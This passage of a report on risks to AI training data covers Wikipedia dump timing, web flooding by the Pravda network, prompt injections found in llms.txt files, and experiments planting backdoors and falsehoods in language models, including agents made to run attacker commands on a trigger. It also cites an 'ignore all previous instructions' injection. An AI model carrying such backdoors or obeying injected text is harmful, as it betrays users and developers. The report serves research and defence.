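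The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and estimated that 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller wikis take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the copying is more predictable. Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because some languages have little other good text online. For example, Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

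The estimates for individual languages are rough because the researchers had to identify the words that editors in each language use for a reversal, and none of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia. They looked for past split-view poisoning but not for past frontrunning. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so somebody could check old dumps and count the edits that volunteers reversed soon after each dump copied them. Some would be ordinary vandalism that was copied by chance, but an unusual cluster on one subject would be worth investigating.

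### What Wikimedia's new dump system changes

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each dump's release so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, though mainly for other reasons, such as reliability.

In January 2026, Wikimedia began publishing the new system's files and switched to monthly dumps without notice. A developer confirmed in a public Wikimedia ticket, *SQL metadata files problem* (2026), that it had dropped the run that started on the 20th of each month and kept the one on the 1st.

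The new schedule halves the number of opportunities for frontrunning, from 24 a year to 12. But each dump now remains the latest for a month, whereas a new one used to begin within three weeks. A bad edit that gets into a dump will therefore probably reach more downloaders before a newer copy replaces it. These effects work against each other, and the schedule alone probably makes little difference to how much bad text reaches AI developers.

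The change in how Wikimedia assembles the files could matter more. The old system reads articles from the wiki one after another. The new one exports them from a central table, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, Wikimedia's tracking ticket for the project. The table receives edits hourly, and software compares it with the wiki's records every day (Wikimedia). The researchers' estimates of when the old system would reach a given article therefore do not apply to the new files.

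The new files can still contain vandalism. Wikimedia's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes a daily comparison in which software looks for edits that are missing from the table or that differ from the wiki's database, then fetches the wiki's version. This only checks that the copy is accurate, so if the current version of an article includes a vandal's sentence, the copy will too.

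The SHA-256 hashes that now accompany the new XML export files also can't be used to detect false content, because a file with a false sentence in it still has a valid hash. Wikimedia's engineers added these hashes in *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*.

The new design doesn't appear to include a waiting period for review, the stronger of the researchers' two suggestions, but it may make one easier to add. Corrections reach the central table soon after volunteers make them, so Wikimedia could in principle choose the text for a dump, wait a day or two, and replace any version that a trusted editor had reversed in the meantime. It would have to make sure that the wait didn't let in newer bad edits.

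A new measurement would therefore be needed to tell whether the new system is more or less exposed than the old one. Many AI developers may not have moved to it. They have often used a file called pages-articles, which contains the current text of every article and leaves out the discussion pages. The old system still produces that file, and a Wikimedia Foundation developer wrote in early 2026 that there was no plan to remove it. However, the project's stated aim is to turn off the old system's text exports, and by August the Foundation was steering users to the new files on its download page. The weakness that the researchers described in 2023 probably remains for anyone still using pages-articles.

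### Flooding the open web

Someone who wants false pages in Common Crawl's archive can publish them on their own website and wait for a crawler to visit. They don't need a lapsed domain or a well-timed edit, and no volunteer will reverse what they write.

Carlini and colleagues considered this harder to prevent than the other two. A changed image can be compared with the original, and an editor may notice a bad edit, but the open web has neither safeguard. Honest site owners also completely rewrite their pages from time to time, so a large change between crawls is not good evidence of tampering.

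Some obstacles exist, but they were designed to solve other problems. Common Crawl ranks sites by their links, so a new site that nobody links to will contribute few pages, if any. However, this ranking measures attention rather than accuracy. C4's filtering rules would let through a false article in fluent prose as easily as an accurate one.

An outsider can put false or harmful text into Common Crawl without owning a website. Google, whose security researchers have searched the archive for malicious text, notes that it includes blogs, forums and their comments, though little from social media. A stranger's comment on a reputable site can therefore enter the archive if the site's owner doesn't moderate it.

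The best-known suspected case of flooding is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had so few human readers that the nonprofit suspected they were meant for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". That inference about motive is reasonable given the numbers, but the operators might equally have wanted to influence search engines or show their sponsors an impressive volume of work.

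Two audits in 2025 tried to measure the effect on chatbots and reached very different results. In March NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of their answers. It had put each of 15 claims to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to write something that promoted it. In August Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported that four chatbots repeated such claims in only 5% of answers.

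Much of the gap probably comes from the questions asked. A chatbot that agrees to write a propaganda article on request has behaved badly, but its answer is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would read or where the chatbot found the claim. The 5% figure is probably the better guide for someone who asks a chatbot an honest question about the war in Ukraine. NewsGuard's figure better reflects how chatbots respond to people who already believe a falsehood or want help spreading it. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though that does not make its results wrong.

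The audits' results were much closer on how often chatbots cited the network's websites. NewsGuard found links to them in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, while Alyukov and colleagues found references in 8%. In the second audit, the chatbots often warned that the source was unreliable. The references were concentrated in answers about narrow subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, so a search returned little besides the network's articles. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage *data voids* and argue that they explain the results better than deliberate grooming does.

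Neither audit shows that the Pravda network had corrupted any model's training data. When a chatbot links to an article, it has usually found that article through a live search, which a model with flawless training data could also do. When a chatbot repeats a claim without a link, the model might have learned the claim in training, but the source could have been the state media that the network copies or a fact-checker's article that quoted the claim to refute it.

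A better test would compare models trained before and after the network began publishing, with live search turned off. Researchers could also count the network's pages in each Common Crawl archive, then check how many remain in derived datasets such as FineWeb. This would at least show how much of the material reached datasets that developers might train on.

The remedy depends on whether the chatbot found the claims in a live search or learned them in training. A company that finds its chatbot citing the network can block those websites from its search results the same day. If the claims are in the model's weights, the company may have to retrain the model. Stewards such as Common Crawl can address the material that reaches training data, but they have no control over what a chatbot finds in a live search.

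Carlini and colleagues suggested that developers might accept a pairing of image and caption only if it appeared on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt them all. The Pravda network shows why this defence would be difficult to apply to factual claims, since a publisher with 150 websites can make one claim look like widespread agreement. A developer would need to count independent publishers rather than websites, and ownership is often hard to establish from the pages themselves.

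### Instructions addressed to AI models

Some website owners already put *prompt injections* in their pages, which are text that tries to make an AI model follow the writer's instructions instead of its user's. A prompt injection usually takes effect when a chatbot or AI agent reads the page during a task, whereas data poisoning changes the model itself. But crawlers copy these pages too, and counting them gives some idea of how many people are trying to manipulate AI systems through the open web.

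Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page's code that human readers do not see. A refiner would remove some of this text when extracting plain text for training, because the software drops comments and other code. Ordinary text that is only hidden from view might well survive.

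Common Crawl did its own smaller study in 2026, using llms.txt files. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in 2024 to let websites give language models a short summary and a list of their most useful pages. For its July crawl, Common Crawl requested the file from a large random sample of the websites it could reach and collected 584,107 files that were not empty (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026).

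Only ten files matched the strictest test for prompt injection, and the staff read them and found that four were genuine. One told the model to ignore all previous instructions, behave like a dog and fetch another file. Another asked it to become a catgirl. A third was a joke about crawler logs, and the fourth was a security researcher's clearly labelled trap. Three of the six false alarms came from pages that explained how language models work and quoted their control codes as examples.

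Milder attempts at influence were more common. The software found gentle steering in 3,793 files, such as a request to focus on certain pages. It found promotion in 102, such as an instruction to always recommend the company's product. The full report, Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* (2026), adds that 1.2% of the files matched a list of spam terms and 2.5% were advertisements for unused domains.

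These results are reassuring about the summer of 2026, but they have limits. The software searched for particular phrases, so it would miss an instruction worded differently, and a single crawl cannot show whether the numbers are rising. Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* (2026) points out that the analysis also cannot show whether any AI system reads the files. An earlier study by the marketing software company Ahrefs found that 97% of llms.txt files received no requests, so attackers may have had little reason to use them.

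Some website owners misunderstood the format in a different way. 32 of the files appeared to refuse access to Common Crawl's crawler. The staff could check robots.txt, the file that the crawler obeys, for 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler outright. The owners may believe they have opted out while their pages are still entering the archive.

About 68% of the files came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone produced 41%, or about 241,000 files. A change to Wix's template could therefore put a false or malicious line on hundreds of thousands of otherwise unconnected websites, whereas a change to one owner's file affects only one.

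## How much can a small amount of tampered data change a model?

False text in a crawl matters to an AI developer only if training on it changes the model. Researchers test this by altering some training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean data. In recent experiments, a few hundred documents among billions of words were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour. Changing what a model says about a well-covered subject probably takes more documents. Later training removes some of these changes but not others.

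### Shares and document counts

Researchers measure the amount of tampered data either as a share of all the training text or as a number of documents. If n tampered documents average L tokens each and the training set has T tokens, the share is nL/T. The choice of measure matters because training sets keep growing. If tampering works only above a certain share, an attacker has to write more every time developers collect more data, and the largest models are the safest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives no protection.

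The table below assumes 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the main experiment on this question. At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens.

| Training set | Tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the experiment | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| Largest model in the experiment | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
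| Meta's Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 0.000021% | 1.2 million |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

In earlier research, tampered documents often made up 0.1% of the training data, which would be nine million documents for Llama 3. Few outsiders could insert that many, but 250 is much more realistic.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested which measure predicts success. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents into each training set at random positions. They also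 trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and twice as much. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

Training on the documents gave the models a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These models wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Anthropic says the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after the main training. Many of the more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

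The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, token by token. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 tampered documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference.

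Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents produced an increase of about 240 in the smallest model and at least 400 in the others. This difference gives developers of large models no reason to worry less, since the smallest model was the least affected.

Clean text probably doesn't weaken a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely teaches the model a different response to it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

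Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further tests. In one, they continued training a model from Pythia, EleutherAI's open family of language models, so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the tampered share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many tampered examples the model had seen. In the other, they altered the data for *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that the model answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

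Clean data sometimes dilutes the effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that taught a model to answer a user called Michael in German. With 1,500 tampered examples, the model's highest rate of replying in German stayed between 42% and 62%, even when those examples were mixed with 400,000 clean ones. With 500, the rate fell as the researchers added clean data. Oddly, the model hardly learned the behaviour from tampered examples alone. Above some minimum, a fixed number of tampered documents therefore has roughly the same effect regardless of how much clean data is added, but that minimum depends on the behaviour and the training method.

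The main experiment was also well below the scale of current practice. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The experiment did not test whether 250 tampered documents would still work when diluted in that much data.

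### Medical falsehoods and altered images

Unlike a backdoor, a false belief needs no trigger and has to compete with accurate text on the same subject. In January 2025, a team that included the New York University neurosurgeon Eric Oermann reported in *Nature Medicine* on an experiment with medical falsehoods in the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and the Pile contained more than 14 million references to them. The team used an AI model to write convincing misinformation and replaced some of the genuine text with it.

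The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The resulting models repeated falsehoods about the chosen topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects. When the team reduced the tampered share to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Not all of those errors came from the tampering, because a model trained on the ordinary Pile also makes medical mistakes. NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, nevertheless describes the increase in the risk of harm at this level as significant. Its summary wrongly implies that the team altered GPT-4 and Llama 2, when the team actually trained its own models on altered copies of the Pile.

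The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the share of tampered data needed stays at 0.001% as the training set grows, which Souly and colleagues found to be wrong for backdoors. It may be right for medical claims, since a larger dataset also contains a larger amount of accurate medical text. If so, the subjects most at risk are those with little accurate text to outweigh a false claim, such as rare diseases and recently approved drugs.

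Models that match images with text can also be sensitive to small amounts of tampered data. Carlini and colleagues trained one on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy. They left the captions unchanged because an outsider could not alter them. Their attempts to make the model mistake a chosen picture for a different kind of object succeeded 60% of the time, and their attempts to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each attempt targeted one particular picture, so these rates measure how often the attempts succeeded, not the share of all images that the model misread.

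The share of corrupted text does matter for a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared models trained with and without corrupted text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted constants.

Standard theory predicts that a equals 2, meaning that damage grows with the square of the corrupted share, ε. A small share moves the weights away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and near those values the error grows with the square of that distance. Cutting the corruption to a tenth should therefore cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that models learn much of what they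 know from rare examples, which would give an exponent below 2 and make small amounts of corruption more damaging than standard theory predicts. Even so, 250 corrupted documents in Llama 3's training data would probably not change its general quality noticeably, so a developer who watches only for a drop in quality could miss a working backdoor.

### What later training removes

After pretraining, the main training on web text, an AI company trains a model further before releasing it. The company fine-tunes the model on example conversations and often adds *preference training*, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. If these stages reliably removed the effects of tampering, contaminated web data would matter much less.

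Fine-tuning and preference training remove some effects of tampered data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers planted four behaviours by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Producing gibberish, repeating false beliefs and revealing hidden instructions all lasted through both stages. The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests, did not persist as strongly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), preference training on clean data disabled a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made the model answer harmful requests.

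*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained models on FineWeb and turned them into agents that operate a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent ran a command the researchers had chosen. The tampered text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training used clean data.

The behaviour survived every stage and was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally in an ordinary request, the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of the test requests. The rate was 52% at 1.7 billion parameters and 93% at 4 billion. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to put where the agent would encounter it, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was only 10.5%.

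These high rates required about half a million documents. When the researchers used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single model, and 20 times as many documents produced a rate of only 0.8%, so chance clearly played a part. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. A complicated behaviour that has to survive later training therefore seems to need much more tampered data than a simple one.

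Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite pattern for opinions. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

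One possible explanation for all these results is that later training removes a behaviour when it gives the model practice at doing the opposite. Safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but it is unlikely to include the trigger for an unusual computer command. Hu and colleagues' preference training used the same public collection of human judgements as the experiment that switched off a backdoor, yet it left their planted command almost unchanged. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, and other differences between the experiments could also explain the results.

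### Detection after training

Ordinary benchmarks did not detect the tampering in either of the experiments with the most serious behaviours. Oermann's team found that their altered models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. On general tests, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with tampered data and 58.3% without it. A test can reveal such changes only if its questions contain the backdoor's trigger or mention the drug about which the model has learned false information.

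Specialised methods do better when the planted behaviour is simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

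A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close in meaning to one model's trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would learn the trigger's approximate meaning and would still have to find the exact phrase.

Checking a model's answers avoids the need to find a trigger. Oermann's team compared medical statements in the answers with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. NYU Langone reports that the method caught 91.9% of harmful answers. The method depends on a reliable database, which many subjects other than medicine lack.

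Finding the altered documents before training would be even better, but that is also difficult. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a mix of 100 tampered examples and about 5,000 clean ones, and most of the filters found none of the tampered examples.

### Filtering and adding text to make models safer

Developers can also change training data to make a model safer. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that these models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering is especially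 useful for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can remove a trained refusal more easily than add knowledge the model never had. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025 from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model's accuracy above random guessing on questions about these weapons fell by about a third, with no significant loss of useful abilities. In both experiments the researchers had to remove a whole body of knowledge, which is very different from adding a few hundred documents.

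Text about AI itself can affect how a model behaves. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), again with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data reduced the rate at which the model chose misaligned actions in their tests from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The researchers asked models what they would do in described situations, so the results are only indirect evidence of what an AI agent would do with real access to a company's computers.

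Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined several of these methods in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer form and added examples of refusals. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks.

These results are the main reason that data stewards matter for AI safety. Pretraining data influences what a model knows and how it behaves, and later training does not always correct problems that begin there. A refiner who publishes a carefully filtered dataset can make many models safer, including those of small developers who could not afford to filter the data themselves, and someone who secretly altered that dataset could harm just as many. This matters more as people give AI agents access to their computers and accounts because, as Hu and colleagues' experiment shows, a planted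 behaviour can then cause an action as well as a bad answer.

### Why real attacks may be harder

Nearly all of these researchers put tampered documents straight into the training set, but an outsider's text first has to get through collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that comments on public websites would get through by simulating the process on Common Crawl pages rather than posting on real sites. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of those comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for a recent open model. Together, these figures give a chance of about 0.13% for a randomly chosen page, so getting 250 documents into the data would mean trying about 190,000 pages. An automated campaign might manage that, but website owners would have many chances to notice it.

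Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in this simulation. Rewriting the text with an AI model, as some developers now do, removed most of the effect of gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. The best-known result is that 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, but some developers' processing would probably remove that behaviour. The largest labs' private filters may be stricter than the open ones Graf and colleagues used, but outsiders can't check.

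Researchers have also tested only narrow behaviours. Gibberish, a switch to German and a fixed command are easy to recognise and therefore easy to measure. A planted tendency to write subtly insecure code would be more useful to an attacker, but the model would have to adapt the flaws to each program. Hu and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether such a behaviour would last as well. Anthropic also argues that defenders have an advantage, because attackers must commit to their documents first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the model.

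No public evidence confirms that anyone has changed a major commercial model by tampering with its pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues searched for past tampering and found nothing malicious, but they searched only images. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden until someone used its trigger phrase, and an investigator searching the training data would not know which phrase to look for.

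## Can an organised group or a government take control of a source?

Wikipedia survives brief malicious edits because other volunteers undo them. That protection fails if the people making the bad edits also control who may edit. *Capture* means that a group or government gains lasting control over what a data steward publishes. A nationalist group captured the Croatian Wikipedia and controlled it for about a decade. The Wikimedia Foundation has since banned groups of editors on the Chinese, Arabic and Persian editions over similar concerns.

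Each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions is largely self-governing. Editors choose administrators and the *bureaucrats* who appoint them. In some editions they also choose *checkusers*, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and so detect one person using several. To take control, a group first wins these roles, often in elections that a few dozen votes can decide. Its opponents then leave in frustration, or the group blocks them. The group can then enforce the rules against its critics while letting its own members break them.

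### The Croatian edition

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, about how this happened. The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was almost the only active bureaucrat, so new administrators needed that person's approval. Another filled administrator and checkuser posts with friends. A steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all editions) said that one of these checkusers later fabricated technical evidence to protect that administrator from an investigation. The group settled its positions in private chats and then presented them on the site as consensus.

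One administrator, citing the rule against hate speech, blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias. Administrators also repeatedly deleted another editor's additions on LGBT subjects, citing minor faults in language or style. The edition had no written blocking policy and no procedure for removing an administrator, so these editors had little basis for an appeal.

Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian Wikipedia article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". It gave deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's later description of the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".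 Nothing suggests the Croatian government was behind the group, and in September 2013 the education minister told pupils and students not to use Croatian Wikipedia.

Most of Croatian Wikipedia was still ordinary encyclopedia text. In a 2011 study by Kubelka and Šoštarić, experts compared a sample of its articles with Croatia's national encyclopedia and judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, compared with 98% of the national encyclopedia's. A developer who checked a random sample would probably have accepted the whole edition. Google's multilingual BERT, released in 2018, learned Croatian from these articles, though nobody appears to have tested what it learned about Jasenovac. A waiting period before each dump would not have helped, because the trusted editors who were supposed to correct false statements were protecting them.

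*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that editors had complained since about 2007 and newspapers since 2010. Volunteers from across Wikimedia banned the leading administrator, known as Kubura, in November 2020 after a public discussion. He had used about 80 false accounts. Other members of the group lost their powers in March 2021, and the Foundation published an outside expert's assessment that June. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

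The expert traced the problem to an early decision to give Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian separate editions, although their speakers understand one another. The split sorted editors by nationality and political outlook, so each edition had less internal disagreement. He recommended that the editions choose administrators jointly and consider merging. Kharazian and colleagues reply that the split cannot fully explain the capture, because the Serbian edition came from the same split, had about as many readers and was as attractive a target for nationalists, yet no group captured it. They argue that the Serbian founders protected it by sharing power early. Anyone could become an administrator after a month and a bureaucrat after two. Serbian editors also wrote rules for removing administrators and for deciding who could vote, and they formed a national chapter that brought in outside scrutiny.

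This account explains convincingly how the Croatian group kept control, but less convincingly why it succeeded there and not elsewhere. The comparison relies mainly on two editions and on memories of events up to 18 years earlier. The Serbian edition also had more people to defend it, with about 318 active editors a month compared with 181 on the Croatian edition, although part of that gap exists because the Croatian group drove people away. Giving newcomers powers after a month would also help an infiltrator. It probably worked on the Serbian edition because the newcomers were numerous and disagreed with one another. One Serbian editor remembered an even split between liberals and right-wingers.

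### The Chinese edition

On 13 September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia, removed the administrator rights of twelve and warned another twelve. Thirteen of the nineteen people it banned or demoted belonged to Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group without official recognition, according to The Signpost's *New CEO, new board members, China bans* (2021).

Two months earlier, Hong Kong Free Press had reported that someone in the group's chat suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police. The Foundation now said that some users had been "physically harmed", without giving details, and that outsiders might extort or persecute volunteers to get personal information. It had withdrawn access to such information from volunteers on the Chinese and Persian editions about two weeks before the bans.

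The Foundation also accused members of the group of recruiting voters outside the site to win administrator elections. *Wikimedians of Mainland China were warned*, by the editors 1233 and Chan (2021), describes repeated attempts to remove one administrator and attributes their failure to votes the group had gathered in this way. When 1233 tried to raise the problem, members of the group called him a supporter of Hong Kong independence, which made him a target for mainland editors. A mainland editor told Lam, in *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban*, that members of the group protected one another and that friendly administrators lifted any penalties they received.

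The group replied that it had received no warning and no chance to answer. It also argued that it could hardly have taken control, because mainlanders made up only about a third of the edition's editors and its own members were a small part of that third. But a small group could still take control, because administrator posts matter more than a majority of editors. Stand News, a Hong Kong outlet, counted 38 administrators from the mainland, as many as from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau combined, though many of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the group. In 2021 editors were still fighting over articles on the Hong Kong protests, which suggests that nobody had achieved the control that Kubura's group had over the Croatian edition.

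Maggie Dennis, the Foundation vice-president who announced the bans, said she had no information that would lead her to blame the Chinese state. The mainland editor Lam interviewed also thought journalists had misread the Foundation's word "infiltration", which the editor took to mean damage to the community's self-government, not espionage. In 2023 former members of the group launched their own encyclopedia, Qiuwen Baike, which began as a copy of the Chinese edition. Wikipedia's licence allows them to copy and change its text. An AI developer who collects text from both could mistake two versions of the same article for independent sources.

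### The 16 bans of December 2022

The Foundation gave less explanation for its next large action. On 6 December 2022, after an investigation that began in January, it banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa. It said users with close connections to "external parties" had coordinated their edits to serve those parties' aims, but it did not name the parties.

A month later two rights groups, SMEX in Lebanon and Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN), named the Saudi government. The murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi had co-founded DAWN. DAWN's *Saudi Arabia* (2023) also linked the bans to the imprisonment of two Saudi editors, Osama Khalid and Ziyad Alsufyani, then serving sentences of 32 and 8 years. The Foundation disputed most of this account. Kolbe and JPxG (2023), in *Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia*, checked both versions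 against public records on the site.

| Disputed point | Rights groups | Wikimedia Foundation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the 16 lived | At first, all in Saudi Arabia; later, at least nine | Unlikely that all lived there; it does not know where volunteers live | The Saudi volunteers' group listed seven of the ten banned Arabic editors as members |
| Their roles | At first, all administrators | Not all administrators | Seven were administrators of the Arabic edition |
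| Saudi state control | The government recruited them | Its investigation made no such finding | Some edits promoted Saudi state projects or softened an account of Khashoggi's detention |
| Connection with the two prisoners | Part of the same Saudi effort | None | Both men had lost their administrator rights years before their arrest, through inactivity |

The rights groups' release had other weaknesses. It dated the two men's arrest to September 2020 but their sentencing to that summer, before the arrest. DAWN's advocacy director later said in Context's *Wikipedia Middle East editors ban shows risks for creators* that the banned editors "were pressured or recruited, we are not sure", a more cautious claim than the release made. But the Foundation's denial was also narrow. Gizmodo's *Saudi Arabian Espionage Operation Reportedly Forced Wikimedia to Ban Saudi-Based Team* reports that the Foundation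 objected to the word "infiltrate" and to errors about where the editors lived and what roles they held. The Foundation did not say whose interests the editors had served.

The public evidence supports the conclusion that editors coordinated for an outside interest and that some of their edits favoured the Saudi government. It doesn't show whether officials gave them instructions or they acted out of sympathy. The Foundation presumably knows more, but it argues that publishing details could endanger the people involved. That concern is reasonable in this case, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to check the decision.

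Two of the banned administrators were also checkusers, so they could see other editors' internet addresses. In a country that imprisons people for what they publish, this access may matter more than any change to an article. A government also doesn't need to win roles on a site if local editors already avoid subjects they could be imprisoned for writing about.

The bans removed seven of the Arabic edition's 26 administrators at once. Its editors voted 38 to 2 for a statement that condemned the Foundation's secret investigation as well as attempts to manipulate the encyclopedia. They said the loss had set the community back years, partly because two of the seven also ran automated maintenance programs. A mass ban can end one group's influence but leave an edition with fewer people to resist the next group that tries to take control.

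### Why small editions are most exposed

A group needs fewer people to control a smaller edition, but it may also gain less by doing so. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions each had only about 40 active editors a month, yet Kharazian and colleagues found no sign that anyone had captured either. They argue that this is because neither edition had both a large audience and readers who would respond to nationalist history. An edition is most at risk when it has many readers and few editors. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition, for instance, complained of abusive blocks, false accounts and distorted articles on the Armenian genocide. The complaint led to one administrator's removal in 2019, but a steward acknowledged that the underlying problems remained.

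A small edition can also fill with bad text without anyone intending harm. In August 2020 a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles in the Scots edition, about a third of the total. Many consisted of English sentences with some words swapped for Scots ones from a dictionary. The articles had accumulated over about seven years, starting when the teenager was about 12. The teenager had become an administrator, and apologised when the story came out.

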